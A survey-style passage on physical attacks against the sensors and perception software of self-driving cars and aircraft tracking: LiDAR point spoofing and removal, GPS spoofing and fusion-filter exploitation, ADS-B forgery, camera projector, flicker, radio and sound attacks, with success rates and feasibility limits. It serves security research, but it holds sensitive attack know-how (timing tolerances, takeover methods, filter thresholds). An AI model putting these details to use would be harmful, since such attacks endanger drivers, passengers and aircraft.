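To fool a perception model, the attacker has to produce a reading that the model gets wrong. Let p be the attacker's physical parameters, such as the pitch and loudness of a sound or the position and timing of a laser. Let S(world, p) be the sensor reading that results. The attacker's problem is to

minimise L(f(S(world, p)), t), with p in P

where f is the perception model, t is the output the attacker wants, L measures how far the model's output is from t, and P is the set of parameters that the equipment can produce.

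In a digital adversarial example, the attacker replaces S(world, p) with x + δ and can change every pixel separately. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers. An attacker using a light source with five adjustable settings controls only five numbers. As long as the image changes smoothly with the settings, the reachable images form at most a five-dimensional surface in a space of 6.2 million dimensions. Most of the pixel patterns that would fool the model are not on that surface.

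Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, measured such a set for a 16-beam LiDAR. Their equipment could reliably create about 60 false points within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. They targeted the perception software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. The software divides the road into 512 × 512 cells and calculates eight features for each, about 2.1 million numbers in total, but 60 points can fall in at most 60 of the 262,144 cells.

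Cao and colleagues first added false points to recorded road scenes without considering the model. They replayed earlier attacks, tried 100 different angles and generated 100 random patterns, but none produced a false obstacle. They then used full knowledge of the model to adjust the points' distance, direction and height within the measured limits. Standard optimisation created a false obstacle about 5 m in front of the car in 30% of attempts, but often got stuck on solutions that no small change could improve. Starting the search from many sampled positions raised the success rate to about 75%.

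These rates count obstacles that the perception software reported when false points were added to the data by computer. The 60-point limit also applies only to one sensor and one set of equipment from 2019, and Cao and colleagues expected better equipment to raise it. Still, the difference between zero and 75% shows why access to the sensor isn't enough. It also shows that having fewer options can help the attacker, because there is less to search. According to Xiao and colleagues, attackers who can't calculate the best direction of change have used methods such as trying a grid of settings.

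Cameras impose different limits. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) shone a projector into a camera so that reflections inside the lens formed a faint second image, whose location depended on the projector's position. This image had a resolution of at most 32 × 32 projector pixels at 1 m. By their formula, the number of pixels falls with the square of the distance, leaving 8 × 8 at 4 m. Unlike a digital attack, which can darken any pixel, a projector can only add light, although the camera's automatic exposure may darken the background. Man and colleagues included these distortions in the optimisation. At short range, they made the classifier give the intended wrong label to up to 100% of images, but this rate fell sharply with distance.

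### Timing and alignment errors

The attacker can't set p exactly. A setting is useful only if it still works after small errors e in timing, aim and distance, so a more realistic goal is to

minimise the average of L(f(S(world, p + e)), t) over the likely errors e

An attacker needs a pattern of LiDAR pulses that still works when the timing is slightly off. If all the pulses are 10 nanoseconds late, the false object appears 1.5 m farther away but keeps its shape. If each pulse has a different timing error, the shape breaks up. Suppose each of 60 points independently has a 95% chance of landing close enough to its intended place. The chance that all 60 do is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A detector can usually tolerate some stray points, so the attack would probably succeed more often than that.

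The difficulty also depends on the attacker's goal. Jiang and colleagues distinguish attacks that disrupt a system from those that force it into a chosen state. A continuous radio wave, which needs no synchronisation, may be enough to disrupt a system, but forcing a chosen state usually requires control over the signal's timing or strength. In almost all the radio-wave attacks of this kind that they reviewed, the attacker could watch the sampler's output while adjusting the signal, an assumption that is unlikely to hold for a roadside attack. The effect also changes with distance and angle, so many of these attacks work only on stationary targets.

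### Does a second sensor help?

Designers often add a second sensor on the assumption that an attacker is unlikely to fool both. If an attack fools each sensor with probability 0.1, and the two failures are independent, it fools both with probability

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1% of the time. But the individual rates don't establish independence. Two sensors that each fail 10% of the time could fail together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time.

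If a common cause fools both sensors 8% of the time, and each sensor's total failure rate is still 10%, joint failure is at least eight times as likely as it would be if the sensors failed independently. Adding a third independent sensor would reduce the joint failure rate to 0.1%, but if the common cause affected that sensor too, all three would still fail together at least 8% of the time.

The effect on the whole system depends on how it combines the sensors:

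| The system makes the error when | Independent failures | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors are wrong | 1% | 8% |
| One preferred sensor is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Either sensor is wrong | 19% | 12% |

A car that brakes if either of its two sensors reports an obstacle is easier to stop with a false obstacle than a car with one sensor.

A common cause can affect several sensors at once. Xiao and colleagues rate redundancy as ineffective against interference that travels through cables, because the injected signal can reach every sensor. Two identical motion sensors may also resonate at similar frequencies, so one sound could disturb both. Dissimilar sensors are harder to fool together. Different models of motion sensor usually resonate at different frequencies, and a sound that shakes an accelerometer won't normally create a matching object in a camera image. The 8% in the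 example is an assumption, and an auditor would have to measure the real figure by attacking the sensors together.

### A possible path and a practical one

If the transfer functions are correct, formal analysis can prove that a path exists from a physical signal to a false reading. Researchers can also use it to decide where to look for new attacks. Yan and colleagues show that known attacks on microphones and gyroscopes contained all the steps of a 2017 attack that used sound to control accelerometers. By the same reasoning, they predicted that sound could control a magnetometer, the sensor in an electronic compass. Six years later, Xiao and colleagues still listed magnetometers as possibly susceptible.

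A possible attack path may be impractical. Xiao and colleagues found that attacks using radio waves often worked only within 10 cm, and several required equipment costing more than $10,000. Lasers costing under $100 could blind optical sensors from more than 10 m away, but often needed a fixed mount to stay on target. Jiang and colleagues consider most electronic systems theoretically vulnerable to radio interference, but say that researchers have largely not verified the common claim that stronger equipment would extend the range. In open space, a wave's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so extending the range from 10 cm to 10 m would take at least 10,000 times the power, and more if walls or a metal case were in the way.

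Proving that a sensor has no such path is harder still, because the proof would cover only the responses in the model. Xiao and colleagues note that datasheets usually leave out a sensor's response to the wrong kind of signal, and standard interference tests cover only certain frequencies. Measuring the sensor separately may not be enough either, because mounting it on a circuit board can introduce new resonances. Yan and colleagues point out that a designer who blocks every known step would still force attackers to discover new ones.

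## Laboratory experiments with false position signals

Some researchers have sent false GPS signals or forged ADS-B messages to real receivers and watched the reported positions change. Others have transmitted nothing and instead measured how a false position affects a self-driving car's software.

### How a spoofer chooses the victim's position

A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. Each satellite transmits its own code, a fixed sequence of pulses. The receiver generates the same sequence and slides it along the incoming signal until the two match, which gives the arrival time. The civil codes are public, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can produce signals that the receiver will match in the same way.

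Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*, worked out in 2011 what an attacker has to get right. Suppose a single antenna at distance D from the victim imitates several satellites, and sends its copy of satellite i's signal δᵢ seconds after the satellite sends the original. The receiver then calculates an apparent distance to that satellite of

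Rᵢ = D + c × δᵢ

where c is the speed of light. D is the same for every imitated satellite, so the receiver treats it as an error in its own clock. Only the differences between the delays affect the position, and the attacker can choose them to fit any place on Earth. The attacker can even send a civil signal before the satellite does, because its contents are predictable.

Military signals use secret codes, so an attacker can only record and relay them. A relayed signal always arrives late, so the attacker can't, for instance, set a military receiver's clock forward while leaving its position unchanged.

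A single antenna gives every receiver in range the same false position, with slightly different clock errors. Two receivers at opposite ends of a ship would report the same spot. To keep the spacing between reported positions realistic, the attacker needs several antennas in particular places. With five or more receivers, there is at most one suitable place for each imitated satellite's antenna.

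### Drawing a receiver off the true signal

A receiver is usually already tracking the real satellites, and a sudden loss of signal could warn its operator. A careful attacker therefore begins with false signals that match the real ones at the receiver's current position. The receiver compares the incoming signal with a stored code, and the match between them forms a peak. The attacker places a stronger false peak on top of the real one and then slowly moves it away. The receiver follows the stronger peak, and its reported position drifts continuously.

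Tippenhauer and colleagues tested false position signals on one commercial receiver. A signal generator produced the real and false signals and sent them through a cable. After the receiver had locked onto the real signals, the false ones matched its true position for a minute, then indicated a position that moved away from it. When the two sets of signals had equal power, the receiver followed the false position for a while and then returned to the true one. When the false signals were about 1.6 times as strong, the receiver kept following the false position every time.

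The timing of the false signals mattered more than their power. If all of them were off by more than 75 nanoseconds, the receiver lost its lock on the satellites. Light travels 22.5 m in that time, so the attacker has to know the distance to the victim to within 22.5 m. The receiver tolerated larger errors in the starting position. It eventually followed false signals that began at a point up to 450 m away, although the reported position jumped. An error of about 100 m still allowed a smooth takeover. This is surprising, because an error that large should itself misalign some of the signals by more than 75 nanoseconds.

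These figures come from five runs at each setting on a single receiver, and Tippenhauer and colleagues don't claim that the results hold for other receivers. The cable removed reflections, obstacles and antenna noise, so the figures show the minimum precision an attacker would need.

Attacks through the air have also worked. Tippenhauer and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which researchers in one truck took over a receiver in another. They had to place an antenna close to the receiver at first, but could then transmit from farther away. RNL (2026), a radionavigation laboratory at the University of Texas, reports that its researchers steered a superyacht a mile off course and made an $80,000 drone plummet. In these cases the false position affected navigation directly, without passing through a perception model.

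### Forging ADS-B messages

An ADS-B message contains the aircraft's position as ordinary data, so a forger doesn't need precise timing or to capture a receiver's lock. Each message is 112 bits long and carries the aircraft's address and one kind of data, so position and speed go in separate messages. The forger fills in these fields, adds the checksum that receivers use to catch accidental errors, and transmits the messages. To make the false aircraft believable, the forger keeps sending messages whose positions follow a plausible path.

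*A Limited Demonstration of ADS-B Security* (Burfeind, Bowman and colleagues, 2019) describes flight tests in which the US Air Force Test Pilot School broadcast false aircraft positions. A T-38 training jet carried the transmitter in a pod under its body, and two of its six flights were for spoofing. The crew kept all the false aircraft inside restricted airspace and coordinated with air traffic control. Observers at three sites watched the results on a commercial receiver and on the flight-tracking websites FlightRadar24 and ADSBExchange.

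In one scenario, the jet changed its broadcast identity in mid-air. It first broadcast its true position under the name ANDY 01, along with the position of a false aircraft called BURNR 01. The crew then stopped broadcasting the jet's true position and sent ANDY 01 along a false path. A few minutes later, the jet reached the false position of BURNR 01 and took over that name. Anyone relying on the broadcasts alone would have seen two aircraft cross the area and followed the wrong one.

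The crew flew four versions of this exchange, each lasting between 93 seconds and five minutes. FlightRadar24 displayed only the false tracks. ADSBExchange also displayed the jet's real position, because it compared the arrival times of signals from the jet's ordinary transponder at several receivers. A system with a single receiver, such as SkyScan, cannot make that comparison.

In the other scenario, the jet broadcast its own position and seven false aircraft, spaced 3.7 km apart. The observers saw all eight, but at one point FlightRadar24 showed one of them still flying east after the others had turned west. Burfeind and colleagues think the website had missed some messages and extrapolated the old course. The receiving software fills gaps with its own estimates, so a forger doesn't fully control what a victim sees.

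Gaps in reception were common. In separate tests of the same transmitter, receivers on the ground missed about 31% of messages from 19 km away and 84% from 185 km, even with the jet flying away from them, which was the better direction. False aircraft sometimes didn't appear until the jet turned around. The experiment didn't test an attacker on the ground near the target, who would probably do better. It also didn't follow forged messages past the display, so it doesn't show how often one would lead to a wrong training label.

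### When GPS is only one of several sensors

Self-driving cars rarely rely on GPS alone. Motion sensors track the car's movement, and a program called a LiDAR locator compares laser scans with a stored map to find the car's position. A Kalman filter combines these sources and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. In one dimension, it updates its estimate x with a GPS reading z as follows:

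new x = x + K × (z − x), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the filter's current estimate and R is the variance of the GPS reading. The variance is the square of the typical error, so a larger value means less certainty. If the typical error is 1 m for GPS and 0.5 m for the filter's estimate, then K = P / (P + R) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and a GPS reading that is false by 10 m moves the estimate 2 m. If the other sensors have given uncertain readings for a while and the filter's typical error has grown to 2 m, K rises to 4 / 5 = 0.8, and the same false reading moves the estimate 8 m.

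Most such filters also reject outliers. A common test discards a reading if (z − x)² / (P + R) exceeds 3.84, which would catch a false offset of 10 m in both cases. The attacker has to stay below the limit, and the limit also depends on how certain the filter is:

| | Other sensors confident | Other sensors unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the filter's estimate | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| Weight of GPS | 0.2 | 0.8 |
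| Largest false offset that passes the test | 2.2 m | 4.4 m |
| Resulting shift in the estimate | 0.4 m | 3.5 m |

Uncertainty in the other sensors helps the attacker in two ways, because the filter accepts a larger false offset and also gives it more weight. Accepting the false reading then lowers the uncertain filter's variance from 4 to 0.8, which can make it reject correct readings. Suppose the LiDAR locator recovers and reports the correct position with a typical error of 1 m. This reading is 3.5 m from the estimate, and 3.5² / (0.8 + 1) is about 6.8, so the filter discards it as an outlier.

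In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found this effect in the fusion software of the self-driving system Baidu Apollo and named it the take-over effect. They first tested how well fusion resists GPS spoofing. In a four-minute recording of a real drive, they altered the GPS readings in ten-second windows and searched for the offsets that did the most damage. In 76% of the windows, even these offsets moved the estimated position less than the 0.895 m that would take a car off a local road. In 14%, they moved it more than 2 m, and the error grew exponentially. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate more than 8 cm, so the larger errors depended on ordinary sensor noise.

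An attacker can't see from outside when the filter is unsure, so Shen and colleagues designed an attack, FusionRipper, that infers this from the car's movement. The attacker follows the car and applies a small constant offset to its GPS signal. When the filter accepts enough of the offset, the car steers to correct an error that doesn't exist and drifts the other way. Apollo's normal position error is about 5 cm, so a drift of 30 cm suggests that the filter is giving GPS more weight. The attacker then increases the offset exponentially.

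Shen and colleagues ran the attack on six recordings, starting from every possible GPS reading. They counted an attempt as successful if the estimate moved far enough to put the car off the road or into oncoming traffic within two minutes. With the best settings for each recording, at least 97% of attempts reached the off-road distance and at least 91% reached the oncoming lane. On the Apollo recording, the full attack reached the off-road distance in 98% of attempts, compared with 14% for the constant offset alone, 10% for the exponential stage alone, and about 4% for random offsets.

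The highest rates rely on choosing the settings in hindsight, because the best settings differed for every recording. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings using four recordings and tested them on a fifth, the average rates fell to 84% for leaving the road and 81% for reaching the oncoming lane. A real attacker would have to find such settings by testing on the same model of car. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the position of the victim's car to within centimetres and can make the car's receiver report a chosen position with normal confidence. When the errors in the spoofed positions and in their reported uncertainty were three times as large as expected, the rates on the Apollo recording were still 84% and 74%.

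FusionRipper also succeeded every time against two other fusion programs, but this is weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness. Those programs had errors of more than a metre without any interference, and random offsets defeated them in 73 to 97% of attempts.

Shen and colleagues changed numbers in recordings and, for two demonstrations, in a driving simulator, where the car hit a road barrier and a stop sign. No one transmitted a false signal in any of these tests. The tests used versions of Apollo from 2020 or earlier, so the success rates may not apply to the software cars use now.

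### Small errors that distort a LiDAR scan

A wrong position can also corrupt the input to a perception model. Many LiDARs scan their surroundings with rotating beams, and the car moves while they turn. At 30 metres per second, with 20 rotations per second, it travels 1.5 m during one sweep. A stationary wall that is 20 m ahead at the start of the sweep is only 18.5 m ahead at the end. Software corrects this by adding the car's movement since the start of the sweep to each measured point:

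corrected point = measured point + movement

If the system calculates that the car moved 1.6 m instead of 1.5 m, it places the last points 10 cm too far away. A constant GPS error does not affect the correction, which uses only the movement within the sweep. An error that changes during the sweep shifts each part of the scene by a different amount, which bends the objects in it.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, used this to attack models that detect objects in LiDAR data. They reasoned that fusion would filter out position errors of several metres, so they limited theirs to 10 cm. They took road scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and divided each LiDAR sweep into 100 parts. They then used full knowledge of a detector called PointRCNN to calculate which false trajectory would harm it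 most. The table gives PointRCNN's average precision for the easiest cars to detect, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses cars or reports ones that aren't there.

| Error in the trajectory | Random | Calculated to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Position only | 17.0 | 11.7 |
| Orientation only | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Both | 5.7 | 0.2 |

Errors in orientation do more damage than errors in position because their effect grows with distance. Turning the scan by about half a degree shifts a point that is 30 m away by 30 cm. GPS measures position, but Li and colleagues note that a false position can also disturb a fused estimate of orientation.

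The false trajectories also degraded a different detector, although the attack used no knowledge of its design. The detector's average precision fell from 35.4 to 14.8 across ten types of object, and from 66.9 to 18.6 for pedestrians.

As the random column shows, random position errors caused about 85% of the loss that the calculated attack on position caused, which weakens the case that a clever attacker is the main danger. The comparison isn't exact, because the random errors sometimes exceeded 10 cm, but it suggests that the detector is fragile whenever the trajectory is jittery, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

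It is also doubtful that a GPS spoofer could produce these trajectories. Li and colleagues altered the data in software and did not transmit any signals. The version of Apollo that Shen and colleagues tested takes one GPS reading per second, and a LiDAR can complete 20 sweeps in that time. The shape of the trajectory within a sweep therefore comes mostly from the motion sensors. Li and colleagues also tried a smooth false path, which reduced the score to 12.5, nearly as low as the unrestricted position attack did. But they had to assume that a sweep lasts half a second, because the dataset has labels only at that interval. An error that grows by 10 cm in half a second implies a false speed of 0.2 metres per second. The same error over a real sweep of 0.05 seconds implies 2 metres per second, which would be much more likely to conflict with the motion sensors' readings.

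### Looking for a traffic light in the wrong place

A position error of a metre or two can mislead a camera system without distorting the image. Some self-driving cars store the location of every traffic light on a map. The software uses the car's position to calculate where the light should appear in the camera image, and passes only that region of interest to the model that recognises the colour. If the car's position is wrong, the software selects the wrong part of the image. The workshop paper *Fooling Perception via Location* (2021) is about attacks on the region of interest.

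Simple geometry gives the size of the effect. If the car's position is wrong by a sideways distance e and the light is at distance R, the region shifts by

shift in pixels = F × e / R

where F depends on the camera. For an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, F is about 1,660. At 40 m, an error of 1 m moves the region by 42 pixels, while a lamp housing 30 cm wide covers only 12. Designers therefore leave a margin around the expected location. With 100 spare pixels on each side, the software loses the light once the error exceeds 2.4 m at a distance of 40 m, or 1.2 m at 20 m. The same fixed margin gives less protection as the car approaches the junction.

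Shen and colleagues used the same distance, 2.4 m, to decide when a car on a local road counted as being in the oncoming lane. An attack that reached this distance could therefore also hide a traffic light, if the car used a similar margin.

A car that finds no light may stop. A shifted region that contains a green light meant for the neighbouring lane is more dangerous. The model would correctly report green with high confidence, and the car would treat the light as applying to its own lane. Feng and colleagues warn that attacks on localisation can lead to unsafe actions without high-level checks detecting them. In this case, checking the model's accuracy would reveal no error.

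### The missing link between the antenna and the model

The experiments cover different parts of the path from a false signal to a wrong output:

| Experiment | How the false position entered | What the researchers measured or saw |
|---|---|---|
| Tippenhauer and colleagues | Real signals through a cable | The position reported by one receiver |
| RNL | Real signals through the air | The movement of a yacht and a drone |
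| Burfeind and colleagues | Real broadcasts from a jet | Aircraft on tracking displays |
| Shen and colleagues | Altered GPS readings in recordings and a simulator | The fused position and two simulated crashes |
| Li and colleagues | Altered trajectories in recorded LiDAR data | The output of two detectors |

None of them transmitted a signal and then measured the error of a learned model. This matters because a receiver under attack may not behave as the software studies assume. FusionRipper works only if the victim's GPS reports the false position with normal confidence. In the cable tests, small timing errors made the receiver lose its lock. If a disturbed receiver reported a typical error of 4 m instead of 1 m, the weight of GPS in the unsure filter would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the attacker would lose much of the advantage.

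Shen and colleagues cite cost and the legal limits on GPS spoofing as reasons for not attacking a real car. Sending the false signals through a cable avoids the legal problem because nothing is broadcast. Researchers could feed the signals into a car's actual receiver on a test bench, play back matching LiDAR and camera recordings, and log both the receiver's reported confidence and the resulting errors in the perception model.

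## Laboratory experiments with light, sound and radio waves aimed at sensors

The experiments with false positions each tested only the receiver or only the model. Camera researchers have tested the whole path from sensor to model, because they can shine a light into a lens and run a classifier on the resulting picture. Other teams have aimed radio waves, sound and lasers at sensors, but some of them measured only the change in the sensor's data, or added that change to recorded scenes afterwards.

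### Projecting a road sign into a camera

In the GhostImage experiments, Man and colleagues used a projector to place a faint second image, called a ghost, in a camera's picture. They found a simple rule for where the ghost appears. If the projector is A pixels from the centre of the image, the ghost is on the opposite side of the centre at a distance of

G = A / r

where r is a constant for each ghost (a negative r puts it on the same side). With r = 2, a projector 600 pixels to the left of the centre produces a ghost 300 pixels to the right. The attacker can therefore stand at the kerb and cover a sign elsewhere in the scene. The projector can even be outside the camera's view.

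The main tests used a camera designed for self-driving cars and a classifier that recognised eight types of traffic sign with 96% accuracy. An attacker who knew the camera but not the classifier projected a shrunken picture of the desired sign. The table shows how often the classifier then gave the intended label.

| Distance | False sign on a blank background | Real sign changed into another |
|---|---|---|
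| 1 m | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 10% | 0% |

A classifier that always output the same sign would match the attacker's choice one time in eight, or 12.5%. The rates for false signs at 4 and 5 m are therefore close to chance.

An attacker who also knew the classifier's weights could optimise the pattern and did much better, even though the patterns at 5 m had only 2 × 2 blocks with three colour values each, or 12 numbers to adjust. This was enough to imitate one of eight signs, but it is harder to make a classifier with more categories output a chosen label. In emulated attacks on a model with 1,000 categories, the success rate for a chosen label fell sharply once the pattern shrank to 10 × 10 blocks. A 3 × 3 pattern could still make the same model give a wrong label every time.

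Man and colleagues also tried the attack outdoors, with the camera on a car's bonnet and the projector about 4 m away on the kerb. The optimised patterns caused the sign to be misclassified as intended in 51% of attempts at dusk, 43% at night and none at noon. At dusk and at night, they caused a stop sign to be misclassified as a yield sign every time.

The failure at noon follows from how the camera adjusts its exposure. If the projector delivers light of strength I to the camera and the surroundings deliver E, the scene's brightness in the picture falls to

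E / (I + E)

of its normal level. Man and colleagues found that the attack works best when I is about 4/3 of E, which dims the scene to 43%. At noon E was 40,000 lux, so the projector would have had to deliver about 53,000 lux, some 1,300 times as much as at night. They calculate that a typical projector with a telephoto lens could manage this from 1 m away.

The result also depends on the lens. On a second camera with a simpler lens, the optimised attack created a chosen sign in 75% of attempts at 1 m but 12.5% at 4 m, again the chance rate. Man and colleagues hadn't adapted their model of light and colour to this camera and couldn't switch on its automatic exposure, so a better-prepared attacker might succeed more often.

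### Flickering and infrared light

Many cameras read their image one row at a time, a design called a rolling shutter. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) describes adversarial examples that exploit this design. If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read all its rows, a lamp that flickers 500 times a second completes ten cycles in that time. The picture then contains ten bright bands and ten dark ones, while a person sees a steady light.

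The attacker can vary the brightness from row to row but not within a row, so the pattern is always horizontal stripes. Each row must collect light for much less than one flicker cycle (2 milliseconds here), or the bright and dark phases average out. Cameras use such short exposures mainly in bright surroundings, where daylight tends to overwhelm the lamp.

Infrared light is invisible even without flickering, but it must pass through the camera's filter. The experiment by Khan and colleagues described earlier only simulated an infrared attack, so it gives no evidence about range.

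### Radio waves in a camera's wiring

The conductors that carry electric charge through an image sensor can act as antennas. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) describes this for CCDs, a type of sensor that moves each pixel's charge along a shared path before measuring it. The output for a pixel is roughly

output = gain × (charge from light + charge from the radio wave)

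and the sensor has no means of separating the two charges. The long path gives the wave more places to enter.

To produce a chosen pattern in the image, the attacker has to synchronize changes in the wave with the camera's readout. A camera that records 30 one-megapixel images a second reads a pixel every 33 nanoseconds, so a timing error of one microsecond shifts the pattern by 30 pixels.

Later experiments confirm the effect on other image sensors. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports coloured artefacts and explains that the wave couples best at the device's resonant frequency and that more power makes interference more likely. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes visible changes in pictures after researchers injected a signal into the cable between a small camera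 and a Raspberry Pi, using cables from 16 cm to 1 m long.

In the standard set-up for that experiment, the antenna was 5 cm from the image sensor. An attacker who can get that close to a camera could often cover the lens or unplug the cable instead. The radio attack would be harder for an inspector to notice, but the 2026 results don't show that it works from the roadside. The researchers also studied its effect on pixels shielded from light, to help detect attacks, but this doesn't show how often such a signal would change a perception model's output.

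### Blurring the picture with sound

Some cameras contain an image stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement and compensates by shifting the lens, the image sensor or the finished picture. If sound makes the stabiliser's motion sensor register a movement that never happened, the correction blurs the picture. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used this blur to attack object detectors.

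Researchers first tested whether blur alone could fool an object detector by applying ordinary photo-editing filters to road pictures. The detector found a car in the original picture with a confidence score of 0.997. The score fell to 0.919 with slight blur, and with medium blur the detector missed the car. Other kinds of blur made it label a car as a bus or a person, or report a boat where there was no object.

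In the full attack, the attacker doesn't know the detector's inner workings but can see its labels and confidence scores. A search program tries different blurs and uses the scores to choose which to try next. The attacker also needs a camera of the same model to learn its exposure time, focal length and motion sensor properties.

Ji and colleagues derived how much blur a false reading can produce. For a false sideways acceleration a and a false rotation ω around the camera's viewing direction,

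sideways blur = F × a × T² / (2u), rotation = ω × T

where T is the exposure time, u is the distance to the object and F is the camera's focal length, here measured in pixels. With F = 1,660, an exposure of 1/30 of a second and an object 10 m away, a false acceleration of 10 metres per second squared blurs the object by less than one pixel. A false rotation of 57 degrees a second turns the image by 1.9 degrees, which smears a point 500 pixels from the centre by about 17 pixels. Rotation is therefore much more useful to the attacker in this example. In daylight the exposure might be 1/1,000 of a second, and the same false rotation would cause a smear of only half a pixel. The formulas suggest that the attack should work best in dim light.

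Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) write in *Giving AI a Headache* that Poltergeist succeeded nearly 100% of the time in making popular detectors fail. They note that the attack used ultrasound, which works only at short range because it fades quickly in air. They tested whether low-pitched sound, which travels farther and bends around obstacles, could have a similar effect.

One experiment targeted a webcam that had no stabiliser but had a lightweight, movable autofocus lens. The webcam filmed 100 photographs on a monitor for three seconds each while a speaker played tones of up to 200 Hz. Tones in two narrow bands made the picture shake and blur, and the detection rate fell by nearly 10%. The detector missed objects in some pictures and detected a person who wasn't there in others.

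This extends the older result to cameras without stabilisers, but the effect is much weaker. The attacker also has less control, because nobody optimised the sound to produce a particular error. The detection rate is hard to interpret because Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues define it as the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. An object that the detector misses entirely may therefore not count as a failure.

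The claim about range remains untested because the researchers fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker, so the vibration could reach it without passing through air. Sound at 25 Hz has a wavelength of about 14 m, so it presses on a small camera almost equally from all sides. It may therefore shake a free-standing camera much less than a speaker shakes one attached to it.

### Controlling an accelerometer

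Poltergeist relies on earlier work on motion sensors. WALNUT, a 2017 attack by Trippel and colleagues on accelerometers, combines resonance and aliasing to make the sensor report a steady acceleration. According to Ji and colleagues, this technique, called output biasing, gives fine-grained control over the accelerometer's output, and another team achieved similar control over gyroscopes.

A short sequence of false readings can make navigation software calculate a movement that never happened. If the accelerometer on a stationary machine reports 2 metres per second squared for one second and then the opposite for one second, the software calculates that the machine sped up, slowed down and stopped 2 m away. To produce this sequence, the attacker has to know the sensor's resonant frequency and sampling rate, and reverse the false reading at the right moment.

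As with radio waves, a sound source 10 m away needs at least 10,000 times the power of one 10 cm away, before counting absorption by the air or the machine's casing. Attaching a speaker to the target or taking over one it already contains would avoid most of this loss, and Ji and colleagues include both in their description of the attacker.

### Creating objects in a LiDAR scan

In the 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, optimised laser patterns created a false obstacle in Baidu Apollo's perception software in about 75% of attempts. The LiDAR, a 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16, fires in a fixed sequence, so the attack equipment could detect one pulse and calculate when the next ones would follow. It then fired its own laser after a chosen delay to place a false point.

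Sixty false points were enough, although a nearby car can return about a thousand. One successful pattern contained only 20 false points, but Apollo reported an obstacle made of 283 because it had grouped them with real reflections from the road surface. Part of the weakness was in the preprocessing, since Apollo's grid of cells loses much of the information about height.

The patterns also often kept working when the scene changed somewhat. Cao and colleagues took patterns that had worked on one frame of a recording and added them to the next 15 frames, which covered about 1.5 seconds. On average, patterns with 60 points still created an obstacle more than 75% of the time. Because this figure counts only patterns that had already worked once, the chance that a pattern works on a randomly chosen starting frame and again on a given later frame is closer to 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%.

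The laser tests took place indoors on a 16-beam LiDAR, but the road recordings came from a 64-beam one. The experiment is good evidence that Apollo's software would accept the spoofed points, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could deliver them to a LiDAR on the road.

Later researchers needed less knowledge of the model. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports up to 200 stable false points and an attack that works without access to the model's weights. Detectors have to recognise distant or half-hidden cars from few points, so an attacker can copy such a sparse pattern and place it close to the victim.

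Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, improved the spoofing optics and electronics and injected more than 6,000 points. Their patterns included recognisable cars, people and text. They found that an attacker with this much control can create an obstacle just ahead of the car without exploiting a weakness in the detector. This revises the conclusion of the 2019 study, in which patterns designed without reference to the model failed largely because the equipment could produce too few points over too narrow an angle.

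### Newer LiDARs

Almost all the earlier experiments used the VLP-16 or assumed that other LiDARs would behave like it. Sato and colleagues tested nine models and found that the VLP-16 was the only one on which an attacker could feasibly inject a chosen pattern.

Newer LiDARs have two features that interfere with this attack. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can no longer predict exactly when the next pulse will come, and a false car becomes a streak of scattered points. With pulse fingerprinting, the LiDAR gives its pulses a recognisable form, such as two flashes with a particular gap, and rejects echoes that don't match.

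Manufacturers introduced these features partly to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. The features also block attacks that depend on precise timing, so the high success rates from 2019 and 2020 are weak evidence that attackers can create phantom objects on a newer sensor. However, Sato and colleagues warn that neither feature protects as well as earlier researchers had expected, mainly because of a different kind of attack.

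### Making real objects disappear

An attacker can also use a laser to hide a real object. In a 2017 attack that Sato and colleagues describe, a strong continuous beam overwhelmed the LiDAR's light detector. The attack needed a very powerful laser and hid a 41 × 42 cm metal plate for less than four seconds.

Synchronised pulses are more effective. A LiDAR commonly keeps only one echo for each beam, so a strong false pulse can replace the true one. If the false pulse arrives so early that the point would appear almost touching the sensor, software discards it as noise, leaving no point. Cao, Bhupathiraju and Naghavi (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, removed real obstacles from LiDAR data this way and made three detectors miss them. Their attack covered 45 degrees, which is 8.3 m wide at a distance of 10 m. The false points in 2019 covered 8 degrees, or 1.4 m at the same distance, which is less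 than the width of a car. In the 2022 tests with moving vehicles, 92.7% of attempts removed at least 90% of the obstacle's points.

*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes a similar laser attack called PLA-LiDAR, which can inject thousands of points to hide an object or create a fake one. These attacks also need synchronisation, and Sato and colleagues found that the latest synchronised removal attack does not work on newer LiDARs.

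High-frequency removal is an attack on LiDAR that requires no synchronisation with the sensor. After each pulse, a LiDAR waits briefly for an echo. If the gap between the attacker's pulses is shorter than that wait, at least one false pulse arrives during every wait, however the LiDAR varies its timing. The LiDAR then records false echoes at random distances in place of the true ones.

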